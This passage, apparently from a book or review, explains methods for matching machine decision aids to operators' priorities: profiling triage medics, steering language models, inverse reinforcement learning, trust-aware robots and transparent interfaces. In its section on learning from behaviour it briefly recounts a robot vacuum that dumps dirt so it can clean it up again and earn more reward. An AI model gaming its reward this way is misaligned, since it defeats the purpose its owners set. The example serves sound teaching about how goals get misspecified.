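Preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. The team used far fewer, about 12 for each attribute in one round of testing, and relied on the smooth curve to fill the gaps. Smoothing cannot replace the medic's missing answers, and Cohn and colleagues later judged 12 probes too few.

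The researchers then developed a method called population calibration to learn more from a few answers. A larger group of people first answers both simplified trade-off questions and realistic probes. The researchers use these answers to estimate how likely people at each level of an attribute are to make each choice. They then compare a new person's answers with these estimates.

Bayes's rule is one way to make the comparison. Suppose that people who care strongly about saving the most lives choose the option that saves more patients in 80 per cent of probes, and people who care little about it do so in 30 per cent. A new medic chooses that option in four out of five probes. The probability of these answers is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082 for someone who cares strongly and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0057 for someone who cares little, so they are about 14 times as likely from someone who cares strongly. If the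 two groups are equally common, there is a 94 per cent chance that the medic cares strongly about saving the most lives.

Calibration replaces a scorer's opinion about what each choice means with evidence about which people make it. Cohn and colleagues report that it produced more accurate and individual profiles, mainly on the grounds that the profiles predicted participants' trust better. But a calibrated profile is less personal than it looks, because a medic who reads the probes differently from the calibration group, perhaps through different training, will receive a profile based on that group's reasons for their choices.

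### Measuring how far apart two profiles are

The machine answers the same probes as the person, so it has its own profile. Cohn and colleagues compare the two profiles using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap.

Suppose a medic chooses "save the most lives" in 80 per cent of cases and the machine does so in 60 per cent. The calculation starts with the average of the two, which is 70 per cent for that option and 30 per cent for the alternative. It then measures how far each party is from this average:

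- for the medic, 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.037
- for the machine, 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) = 0.033

The divergence is the mean of these two numbers, about 0.035 bits. If the machine chooses "save the most lives" only 20 per cent of the time, the average is 50 per cent, and both distances, and therefore the divergence, are about 0.28 bits. The gap has tripled, from 20 to 60 percentage points, while the divergence has grown eightfold.

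The divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that an observer gets from a single answer about whether the medic or the machine gave it, when the two are equally likely beforehand. At 0.035 bits the observer learns almost nothing, and at 1 bit the observer can identify the source with certainty.

DARPA asked for an alignment score from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment, the reverse of the divergence scale. A simple way to get this score is to subtract the divergence from 1, which gives 0.965 and 0.72 for the two machines. An operator could easily read 0.72 as a fairly good match, even though that machine usually does the opposite of what the medic would do.

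The measure also compares how often the medic and the machine make a choice, without checking whether they make it in the same cases. Over ten probes, each might choose "save the most lives" eight times, giving a divergence of zero. If their two exceptions fall on different probes, they disagree on four of the ten.

### Steering a language model with words

Hu and colleagues, most of them at the software company Kitware, introduced the programme's basic method of giving a profile to a language model. Their instructions define an attribute and describe how someone high or low on it behaves. For high protocol focus, for example, the instructions tell the model to follow established rules strictly even where the situation seems to call for an exception. The model reads a scenario, writes out its reasoning, then picks an option. The method needs no retraining, so researchers can change the target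 by changing only the instructions.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Hu and colleagues sampled it repeatedly. To aim for high fairness, they took five answers under high-fairness instructions and five under low-fairness ones. Each high-fairness answer added a vote to the option it chose, and each low-fairness answer subtracted one. For example, if three high-fairness answers chose to treat Patient A and two chose Patient B, while one low-fairness answer chose A and four chose B, A would score 2 and B would score −2. Most of the benefit came from the subtraction, since taking five high-fairness answers without it was no better than taking one.

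In *DecisionFlow* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues corrected frequent labelling errors in the 62 scenarios and expanded the set to 200. They also tried a more structured method, in which the language model lists the facts that bear on each option, weights them according to the target attribute, discards those with negligible weight and chooses the option with the highest total. This is close to the weighted sum for the two vehicles, except that the language model supplies the weights. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that matched the target.

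| Model and method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B without attribute instructions (Hu and colleagues) | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama 2 13B with attribute instructions | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Llama 2 13B with added and subtracted votes | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, majority of three answers (Chen and colleagues) | 89.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o with DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% |

The two halves of the table use different versions of the scenarios, so comparing them does not show that the older Llama model is easier to steer than GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues also tried Falcon 7B, another small model, which did not respond to the instructions and stayed below 50 per cent on both kinds of target even with the votes.

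*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets a user compare steered and unsteered models side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The unsteered model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. With instructions for high moral desert, the model first treats the person who tried to stop the thief, and its output cites that person's greater "moral merit". Across the original 62 scenarios, four models with attribute instructions matched their targets 66 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without them. These models gave one answer per question, with no voting. Two versions of Kaleido, a model trained on data about human values, reached 81 and 83 per cent, but only 50 per cent on fairness.

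### Letting arithmetic make the choice

GPT-4o's poor results on low targets suggest that a model's existing tendencies can keep it from following instructions. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern and attributed it to training, which teaches models to favour answers that score high on moral and other desirable qualities. Their solution limits the model to estimating how strongly each option expresses an attribute, based on the attribute's definition and several scored examples. A simple formula then picks the option closest to the target.

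The other team led by Adams applied this method to the medic's choice between the soldier and the enemy. The model scored treating the soldier at 100 for ingroup bias and treating the enemy at 0. The target was 90, so the formula chose the soldier. Without a target, the same system treated the enemy first, citing the rules of engagement. Across all its targets, the method improved the average alignment score by 31 per cent over an unsteered model.

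The designer can inspect the scores and change the target without rerunning the model. But choosing the closest option turns a mild preference into a fixed rule. Suppose treating the soldier first scores 100 and the alternative scores 10, so the halfway point is 55. A medic with a target of 60 would get a machine that always treats the soldier first, and a medic with a target of 50 would get one that never does. To reproduce a medic who sometimes does each, the machine would have to use the medic's whole distribution, for example by choosing at random in the same proportions. That would match the profile, but it seems unlikely that a medic would want a machine to decide close cases at random.

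### Steering towards several attributes at once

Real choices involve several attributes, which the formula in *Steerable Pluralism* treats as coordinates. It selects the option with the shortest straight-line distance to the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for fairness and 0.7 for care. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.2 is √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51 away, and one that scores 0.4 and 0.6 is √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.41 away. The formula selects the second option, although the first is much closer on fairness. It weights all attributes equally, and Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

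They tested the method on two sets of questions from outside medicine, one about moral values and one about the qualities of a chatbot's answers. With small models, it chose the right option about 55 or 56 per cent of the time, averaged over every possible target. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the chatbot questions, which had two answers each. Taking several samples from a model with 70 billion parameters raised accuracy to 68 per cent on those questions, but only to 59 per cent on the moral ones. Written instructions worked less well as the number of attributes in the target rose, and with all five chatbot attributes they were no better than guessing.

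McVay and colleagues, who evaluate the programme for DARPA, report better results from triage. Their steered machines matched targets significantly better than unsteered ones on each of the four current attributes, on several pairs of attributes, and on sets of all four taken from real participants' profiles. The result held for more than one language model. This shows that steering helps, but a machine that does significantly better than an unsteered one may still often choose the wrong patient.

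Most of these experiments used models that were small or are now old. Yamin and colleagues tested newer ones on a single priority, how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to make a needless referral. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for its recommendation. They then compared the two answers over 1,248 cases and inferred the ratio the model was acting on.

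When given a ratio, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's models with reasoning switched on stayed close to it over most of the range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 0.1 or 100. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly moved. Newer models probably explain only part of the improvement, since a ratio of five to one is also a more precise instruction than "high moral desert". With no instruction, the models still acted on a ratio, so if a designer doesn't set the priority, it will depend on the model and its reasoning setting.

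### Retrieving decisions that fit the profile

The programme's other main approach is case-based reasoning, which bases new decisions on similar earlier ones. Cohn and colleagues describe a system that stores past triage decisions, indexed by the patient's medical condition and the decision-maker's profile. For a new casualty, it retrieves decisions that resemble the case and fit the operator's profile, then adapts them. It also simulates how the patient's condition might change. For a medic with high resolve, meaning a tendency to see a plan through, it might favour continuing the original treatment, while for one with low resolve it would favour switching as conditions changed. Its developers checked that each version's decisions reflected the intended level of resolve.

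*Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* presents a case-based system designed to give people reasons they can follow. A precedent is a natural reason to give because a surgeon can look at the earlier patient and judge whether the comparison is fair. But the approach needs suitable precedents, so it is probably weakest in the unforeseen situations that most concern cognitive engineers. Researchers in the programme have also compared language models with older AI methods outside triage, in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

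### The second phase

DARPA originally planned two phases. Researchers would spend 24 months matching machines to a group of trusted people in small-unit triage, then 18 months matching machines to individuals in mass-casualty events. DARPA's *In the Moment teams begin work* (2023) announced the research teams in June 2023, with Soar Technology and Raytheon BBN Technologies responsible for measuring human decision-makers.

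The second phase began in April 2025. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, it adds cyber security, where defenders have to trade off the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. For example, disconnecting an infected server may keep its data secret but leaves its users without a service. The phase also requires machines to handle several attributes that may conflict. DARPA's goal is now for people to prefer delegating to a matched machine over an unmatched one 85 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent.

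Medical work has continued alongside this, including the British trial, in which medics completed desktop scenarios and then triaged simulated casualties in virtual reality.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes how the company's newer systems handle conflicting attributes by predicting how relevant each one is to the case in hand. If a medic has already found every casualty, the preference for searching over staying should not influence whom to treat. Relevance is a weight that changes with the situation, like the officer's concern about discoverability in fog. The probes measure how strongly a medic leans towards each attribute, but the machine estimates how much each one matters for the current patient, and a wrong estimate would produce a priority error even if the medic's profile were perfect.

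## The view that the machine should learn priorities from what the operator does

An accurate profile requires the operator to answer dozens of probes before the work begins. Many roboticists would rather start the machine with a rough guess at the operator's priorities and have it correct the guess as they work together.

One argument for this view is that people are bad at stating what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Few owners would think to forbid this in advance, though any would object if they saw it.

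Questionnaires also take up operators' time, whereas recording the choices they make during a task takes no extra time. Each choice gives some information about the operator's priorities. When the officer in the two-vehicle example sends B instead of A, the decision suggests that the officer gives time a weight below 50 per cent, assuming that discoverability and fuel share the rest equally.

### From watching an expert to being taught by one

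Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and works out which reward function would make that behaviour the best choice. Stuart Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. If the reward function is a weighted sum, the machine infers the weights.

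Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in using this method to align a machine with a person. The first is that a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can solve this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to remove, is that the method assumes people act efficiently, as though nobody were watching, and an efficient expert is often a poor teacher. For example, someone making coffee as fast as possible won't show the robot where the spare coffee is.

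Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the task as a game in which the person and the robot are both scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot assigns a probability to each possible set of reward weights and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Both players score more when the robot's estimate is good, so the best strategy can involve the person teaching and the robot asking questions.

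Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that treated this as expert behaviour would infer only that staples are worth more, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's, even though the robot's estimate is slightly wrong.

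They also simulated people steering a robot around a grid, using 500 random sets of preferences. The robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones.

Later researchers made the human player more realistic. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac et al., 2017), the person chooses actions that teach and the robot interprets them as teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives a method for solving larger games and relaxes the assumption that people act rationally. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that the person can tell what the robot has inferred so far, so the person has to estimate it from the robot's actions. An officer has much the same problem, because it is hard to correct a machine's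 idea of one's priorities without knowing what that idea is.

### Proposals that come with reasons

The machine can let the operator know by explaining itself. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with 135 people, each commanding three robot scouts on a map of 400 squares. The scouts had to balance arriving quickly, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Participants could see how much weight each goal should have, but the scouts started without this information.

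In each round, every scout proposed a route and the participant accepted or rejected it. The scouts then updated their estimate of the weights on the assumption that accepted routes fitted the true weights better than rejected ones. The calculation also assumed that participants were trying to teach, so that out of the eight possible combinations of answers they would tend to pick one that moved the estimate in the right direction.

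A third of the participants saw only the proposals. Another third also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the fastest. The rest saw a full explanation, which added what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. At the end, the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 with no explanation, 0.4 with a brief one and 0.5 with a full one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant.

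Full explanations helped participants work out what the scouts had inferred, while participants who saw only proposals got no better at this during the game. Yuan and colleagues found no difference in trust between the groups, but the scouts always reached their destination, so participants had little reason to stop trusting them.

The participants were following weights printed on the screen, so the experiment shows that a machine can recover known weights from a series of yes-or-no answers. This is easier than recovering priorities that a person has never put into numbers.

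### The searcher and the armoured robot

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Bhat, Shi, Lyons and Yang let participants act on their own priorities. In their simulation, the participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. A drone scans each site and reports the chance of a threat. A recommender robot then advises whether to send an armoured robot in first, and the participant decides. Sending the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds. If the soldier goes in without it and a gunman is inside, the soldier loses 5 points of health.

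The model gives each outcome a reward of −w·h − (1 − w)·c, where h is the health cost, c is the time cost and w is the health weight, between 0 and 1. In a simulation of the same task, Bhat sets the health cost of an unprotected encounter at 10 and the time cost of protection at 10. If the chance of a threat is p, going in unprotected has an expected reward of −10wp, and protection has a reward of −10(1 − w). Protection is therefore better when wp is greater than 1 − w. For a searcher with a health weight of 0.9, protection is better when the chance of a threat is above 11 per cent. At a weight of 0.7 the threshold is 43 per cent, and at 0.5 protection is never better.

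Trust, t, is also a number between 0 and 1. The model draws it from a beta distribution, whose average is α/(α + β). After each site, α rises by a fixed step if the advice turned out at least as well for the searcher as the opposite advice would have. Otherwise, β rises by a different fixed step. For example, if α is 6 and β is 4, average trust is 0.6. If a success adds 1 to α, average trust rises to 7/11, or about 0.64. If a failure adds 2 to β, it falls to 6/12, or 0.5. The steps and starting values vary between people, and the robot estimates them from trust ratings that the searcher gives after each site.

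Whether the robot's advice counts as a failure depends on the searcher's weights. Suppose the robot advises going in unprotected and a gunman is waiting. With a health weight of 0.9, the searcher's loss is 9 without protection and would have been 1 with it, so the advice failed. With a weight of 0.5, the loss is 5 either way, and the advice counts as a success in the model.

Trust also depends on luck, because the robot plans on expected rewards while searchers judge its advice by what they find. Protection is the right advice for a searcher with a health weight of 0.9 when the threat is 30 per cent. But seven in ten such sites contain no threat, and there the advice will look like a waste of time. Bhat found in simulation that trust could fall for this reason even when the robot and the searcher had matching weights.

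The searcher accepts the advice with probability t + (1 − t)q. In other words, the searcher follows the robot on trust with probability t and otherwise makes an independent decision, which agrees with the advice with probability q. The formula for q is

q = e^(κR₁) / (e^(κR₁) + e^(κR₂)),

where R₁ is the expected reward of the advised action, R₂ is that of the alternative, and κ measures how consistently the searcher picks the better option. At κ = 0 the searcher chooses at random.

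After each decision, the robot updates its estimate of the health weight. Bhat and Shi compared a robot that adopted this estimate as its own weight with robots that kept fixed weights. Participants trusted the adaptive robot more when it began without a good estimate.

### What one refusal reveals

Suppose trust is 0.6 and the robot treats health weights of 0.9 and 0.5 as equally likely. Still using equal weights of its own, it advises against protection. A searcher deciding alone would choose protection with probability 0.8 if the health weight is 0.9, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0.5. (The formula for q gives these figures when the threat is 53 per cent and κ is 0.36.)

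- The probability of refusing the advice is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with a weight of 0.9, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 with a weight of 0.5.
- The probability of accepting it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 with a weight of 0.9, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 with a weight of 0.5.

By Bayes's rule, after a refusal the probability that the weight is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. After an acceptance, it falls from 0.5 only to 0.68/(0.68 + 0.88), or about 0.44.

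The robot uses the average of its estimates, which starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.79 after a refusal or falls to 0.67 after an acceptance. If the robot adopted the new average, it would recommend protection when the threat was above 26 per cent after the refusal, or above 48 per cent after the acceptance.

Accepting the advice is weak evidence of a searcher's priorities, because a trusting searcher would probably have accepted it whatever their priorities. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of trust. At zero trust, the searcher decides as they would without any advice.

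| Trust | Chance of a refusal | Probability of the 0.9 weight after a refusal | Probability of the 0.9 weight after an acceptance | Average information from one decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.6 | 22% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.04 bits |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.01 bits |

A refusal is equally strong evidence at every level of trust, since 1 − t multiplies both probabilities and cancels out. But refusals become rare as trust rises. At a trust of 0.9, it takes more than 18 acceptances to outweigh one refusal.

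This is a problem for a designer who wants the machine both to earn trust and to keep learning. One remedy is to have searchers choose before they see the machine's advice. In this example, a choice made beforehand gives more than four times as much information as a response to the advice when trust is 0.6. Doing this at every site would slow the mission, but at a few sites it might be worth the delay.

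### Choosing what to ask

A machine can also ask the operator about priorities directly, usually by showing two options and asking which is better. To choose a question, it can calculate each question's information gain, which is its current uncertainty minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after the operator answers. The last column of the table shows the information gain.

Older methods often used volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out the most sets of weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that this can produce a pair of equally good or bad options, so the person struggles to choose. Information gain takes into account how reliably the person can answer.

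Some uncertainty is not worth removing. If A and B are the only vehicles, A is the better choice whether the weight on time is 70 per cent or 80, so a question that distinguishes between those weights would waste the officer's time. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses questions to distinguish between weights only where they lead to different behaviour. The method outperformed choosing questions by ordinary information gain in tests that included a simulated assistive robot.

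Other people's answers can also reduce the number of questions a system needs to ask. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied preferences about how an AI system explains things. Their program learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, so one answer also changes its estimates for questions it never asks. They scored the results on a scale from 0, for a generic response, to 100, for a response based on the user's full profile. With five questions, the program averaged 80.8, against 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. That model often asked everyone the same questions regardless of their answers.

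Giving every user the average profile without asking any questions scored 75.5, so the five questions added only about five points. Choosing questions adaptively rather than at random saved about one question. The users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real people's answers are noisier and less consistent.

### Interviews by language models

An officer may not think about priorities as choices between two options, and a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an objective that its designer left out. Language models let people describe their priorities in their own words, but on their own they have been unreliable at drawing those priorities out. Bose and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which frontier models tried to find out users' preferences, and 29 per cent of the attempts led to a response that fit the user worse than a generic one.

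*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures partly to the lack of an explicit record of the model's remaining uncertainty. In the system it describes, the language model words the questions and interprets the answers, while a separate calculation maintains a probability for each of 200 possible sets of weights. The system can ask the user to compare two options, say which of two objectives matters more, or confirm a firm limit, such as the officer's ceiling on discoverability. The language model can also propose a new objective during the conversation, and developers can inspect and edit the rules that shape the starting estimates.

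They tested it on five kinds of simulated investor choosing among 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the difference in value to the investor between the best portfolio and the recommended one. After one round of questioning, average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier methods, and after five rounds it was 0.04. Further questions sometimes made the recommendation worse. The test was fairly easy because the investors' hidden priorities took the form of a weighted sum, as the system assumes.

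Results with real people are less encouraging. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and another model tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7 per cent of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the participant did no better than fixed ones.

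An audit of the wrong predictions found that in 85 per cent of cases the transcript contained nothing that favoured the participant's choice over the alternatives. The transcripts did help the model guess personality types, raising its success rate from 33 to 54 per cent. The interviews covered ten broad psychological topics, so they provide little evidence on the value of asking an officer how much delay to accept for concealment. They do suggest that a machine cannot derive a weight from a general statement such as "I am a cautious person".

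Inferring values from ordinary conversation also has limits. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared a chart of their values based on a standard questionnaire with one that a language model had inferred from their chats, without knowing which was which. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Some of them said their chats had shown only a small part of their lives.

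The conversation may even change the priorities it is meant to uncover. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with a language model instructed not to recommend anything or argue for particular values. They then gave more priority to personal interests over social ones than participants who had read a fixed AI-written text. The difference was modest and had almost vanished by the next task, but a machine that recorded their priorities straight after the chat would have stored the temporary change.

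### What else a choice might mean

Watching what people do avoids that problem but has a more basic one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A searcher might refuse advice to go in unprotected because she gives health a high weight, but also because she believes something about the site, has made a mistake or distrusts the robot.

A searcher's choices depend on beliefs about the threat as well as on priorities. If the robot estimates the threat at 30 per cent, choosing protection makes sense only with a health weight above 0.77. But a searcher who has just seen a curtain move may put the threat at 60 per cent, and then a weight of 0.63 is enough. A robot that assumes the searcher shares its estimate will mistake a disagreement about the facts for a difference in priorities, and will recommend too much protection at later sites. Such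 disagreements are likely in Bhat and Shi's task because the robot has prior information about each site that the searcher lacks.

The model allows for mistakes through κ, so its value matters. If the robot assumed a κ of 1 instead of 0.36 in the worked example, the same refusal would raise the probability of the 0.9 weight to 0.92 instead of 0.73, and an accidental refusal would count as strong evidence. In their grid simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots learned best when they expected people to be fairly but not perfectly rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and if a robot expects perfect behaviour, many different weights predict the same path. Li and colleagues likewise report that learning fails when people's choices are too random to distinguish one set of priorities from another. However, κ accounts for random mistakes, not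 consistent ones. For example, a searcher who has just been shot may overuse protection at the next five sites.

The trust-aware model deals with distrust better than with the other explanations, but it still assumes that searchers who don't follow the robot judge the site on its merits. A searcher who always did the opposite of what the robot said would push the estimate up to 0.73, even though those choices revealed nothing about health. A wrong estimate of trust can also make the robot's estimate too low. Suppose a searcher whose trust is 0.9 accepts ten pieces of advice like the one in the example. The probability of the 0.9 weight should fall from 50 to 37 per cent, but a robot that wrongly put trust at 0.3 would cut it to less than 1 per cent. The robot would then recommend more unprotected entries, and the searcher would accept most of those too because they still deferred to it.

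Defenders of learning from behaviour can correctly reply that random slips average out over many choices, but differences in belief do not. Suppose a searcher always switches to protection when the drone reports a threat of 43 per cent. The health weight is 0.7 if the searcher takes the report at face value, but 0.54 if the searcher thinks the drone reports only half the true danger. Observing more choices, however many, cannot show which weight is right.

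A better reply is to collect a second kind of evidence. The robot could ask the searcher how likely they think a threat is, much as Yamin and colleagues asked language models for a probability separately from a recommendation. It could ask only after refusals, since it learns most from them. Refusals are also rare where trust is high, so the questions would take little time. Showing the searcher the inferred weight would also let them correct it, although they might notice only errors large enough to look odd.

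Learning from the operator's choices does not help with the first few decisions. A searcher with 40 sites ahead can tolerate poor advice at the first three, but a surgeon handing over a triage station cannot. Bhat and Shi reduced the problem in one experiment by starting the robot with weights estimated from earlier participants. That works well for operators who resemble those participants. Someone with unusual priorities will still get the worst advice at the start, before they have refused enough of it for the robot to correct its estimate.

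## The view that the machine should show its reasoning and leave the judgement to the operator

A searcher with unusual priorities could avoid some of that early bad advice if the robot showed its starting weights and let the searcher change them. Some designers would go further by having the machine show how it reached its advice and leaving the decision to the operator, who may notice something the machine missed. They doubt that any method of finding out operators' priorities will produce weights that are right for every case.

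The other three approaches have weaknesses that support leaving the judgement to the operator. Work analysis can leave out the people who live along the road. A medic's profile omits any attribute that nobody thought to test, and a robot that learns from refusals can mistake an operator's different belief about the threat for a greater concern about health. Better methods would reduce these problems, but fog or a new order from headquarters can still make good weights wrong within minutes.

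Another reason to show the reasoning is that the operator is responsible for the decision. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, discuss "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Someone who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have such control. An officer who approves "send A, 28 against 46" is in much the same position.

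Armies already check that subordinates understand a commander's priorities. Madison and colleagues describe the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent before they act, so the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back briefing, subordinates explain their plans in detail, including routes and risks. A machine that shows its weights and the plan they produce gives the officer a similar chance to correct it.

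Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, studied people working with artificial agents in morally sensitive situations. The findings suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when the agent explains the possible consequences of a decision, and that they would rather be more involved than give the agent more autonomy.

Good weights are still necessary. The machine needs weights to recommend a vehicle, and a carelessly chosen default will do the most harm when the officer is too busy to look at the display.

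### Goals, reasoning and expected results

A prominent account of what to show is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. The model has three levels, shown here with the two-vehicle example:

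- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. The officer sees where A is and the route the machine wants it to take.
- Level 2 covers the machine's reasoning and the constraints it considered. The officer sees that A is faster, that B is harder to discover, and that the machine believes the road is dry.
- Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain the forecast is. The officer sees that A should arrive in 50 minutes, give or take ten.

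An interface does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its expected result may be enough. Showing only these is risky if the machine has the wrong priorities, because an officer who sees only that A should arrive in 50 minutes will not learn that B would have been better hidden, or by how much.

The model does not specify a level for weights. Chen and colleagues include trade-offs between alternatives in level 2 but do not mention weights. Tatasciore and colleagues, who used the model to design their vehicle display, treated the importance of each objective as roughly level 1. A designer could fill all three levels with "search the area", "A is faster" and "50 minutes" without revealing that time is weighted eight times as heavily as discoverability.

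Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explanation, which means clarifying it. For example, an interface discloses the machine's weights by printing 80/10/10, and clarifies them by adding that the machine would accept eight more points of discoverability to save one point of travel time.

Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If the machine is unreliable, a display that reveals this should make the operator trust it less.

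### What people and machines need to know about each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the ways people and robots depend on each other. One of its examples is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person must then be able to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a machine that compares vehicles saves the officer some arithmetic, but the officer must then be able to check and correct its weights.

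They set three requirements for both the person and the robot. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means each behaves consistently enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the other does, by giving an order or just a warning.

An interface can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. Sanneman and Shah point out that people who can observe the weights may still be unable to predict what the machine will do. An officer who correctly predicts a bad choice still needs some way to prevent it.

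To work out what to support, designers fill in a table that lists, for each part of the task, the capacities it requires, who could perform it and who could help. They use colours to show how well each party could do so. Suppose they mark the machine yellow for judging road conditions, meaning it is not fully reliable, and find that the officer could improve its judgements. The interface should then show the officer which conditions the machine used. Johnson and colleagues aim for sufficient information, not the maximum, and warn that too much can be as big a problem as too little.

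*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) sorts the information a robot should give people by subject. The robot should tell them about its purpose, its current task, how it analyses information, and its surroundings. For example, an operator may think a search robot hovering over one spot is malfunctioning unless it reports that it is checking a victim for signs of life. The robot should also show its assessment of the division of work and of the person's state, such as whether they are overloaded or tired.

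Of these accounts, Lyons's comes closest to requiring that people know the machine's priorities. Lyons wants them to understand how the robot ranks general kinds of behaviour, and when and why it might override a human order. Training is one way to teach this, and would suit a machine whose priorities never change. But an officer who trained with a machine that put speed first also needs to know if someone has since reset it to favour concealment.

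Lyons's list of what the robot should show it understands does not include the person's priorities. A robot that estimates from refusals how much weight a searcher gives to health should arguably disclose that estimate too. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a later extension of the three-level model, calls for transparency in both directions as machines develop from tools into teammates.

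### Showing the work instead of the machine's reasoning

Ecological interface design displays the limits and trade-offs of the work so that operators can judge a situation for themselves. Designers find these limits and trade-offs through work domain analysis. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, based the approach on three ways people control their actions: practised skill, familiar rules, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. They wanted displays to support all three without making people think harder than the task requires. Flach (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design*, likewise treats finding the constraints on the work as a fundamental goal of the analysis and the basis for building an interface.

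*What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) gives several examples. Vicente organised the display for DURESS, a simulated process plant, around balances of mass and energy. If more water flows into a tank than out and the level does not rise, there must be a leak or a faulty sensor. The operator can see this even if nobody foresaw the fault or wrote an alarm for it. A flight display by Amelink and colleagues is based on an aircraft's potential and kinetic energy. A pilot who is too low and too fast can exchange speed for height, but one who is too low and too slow needs more engine power.

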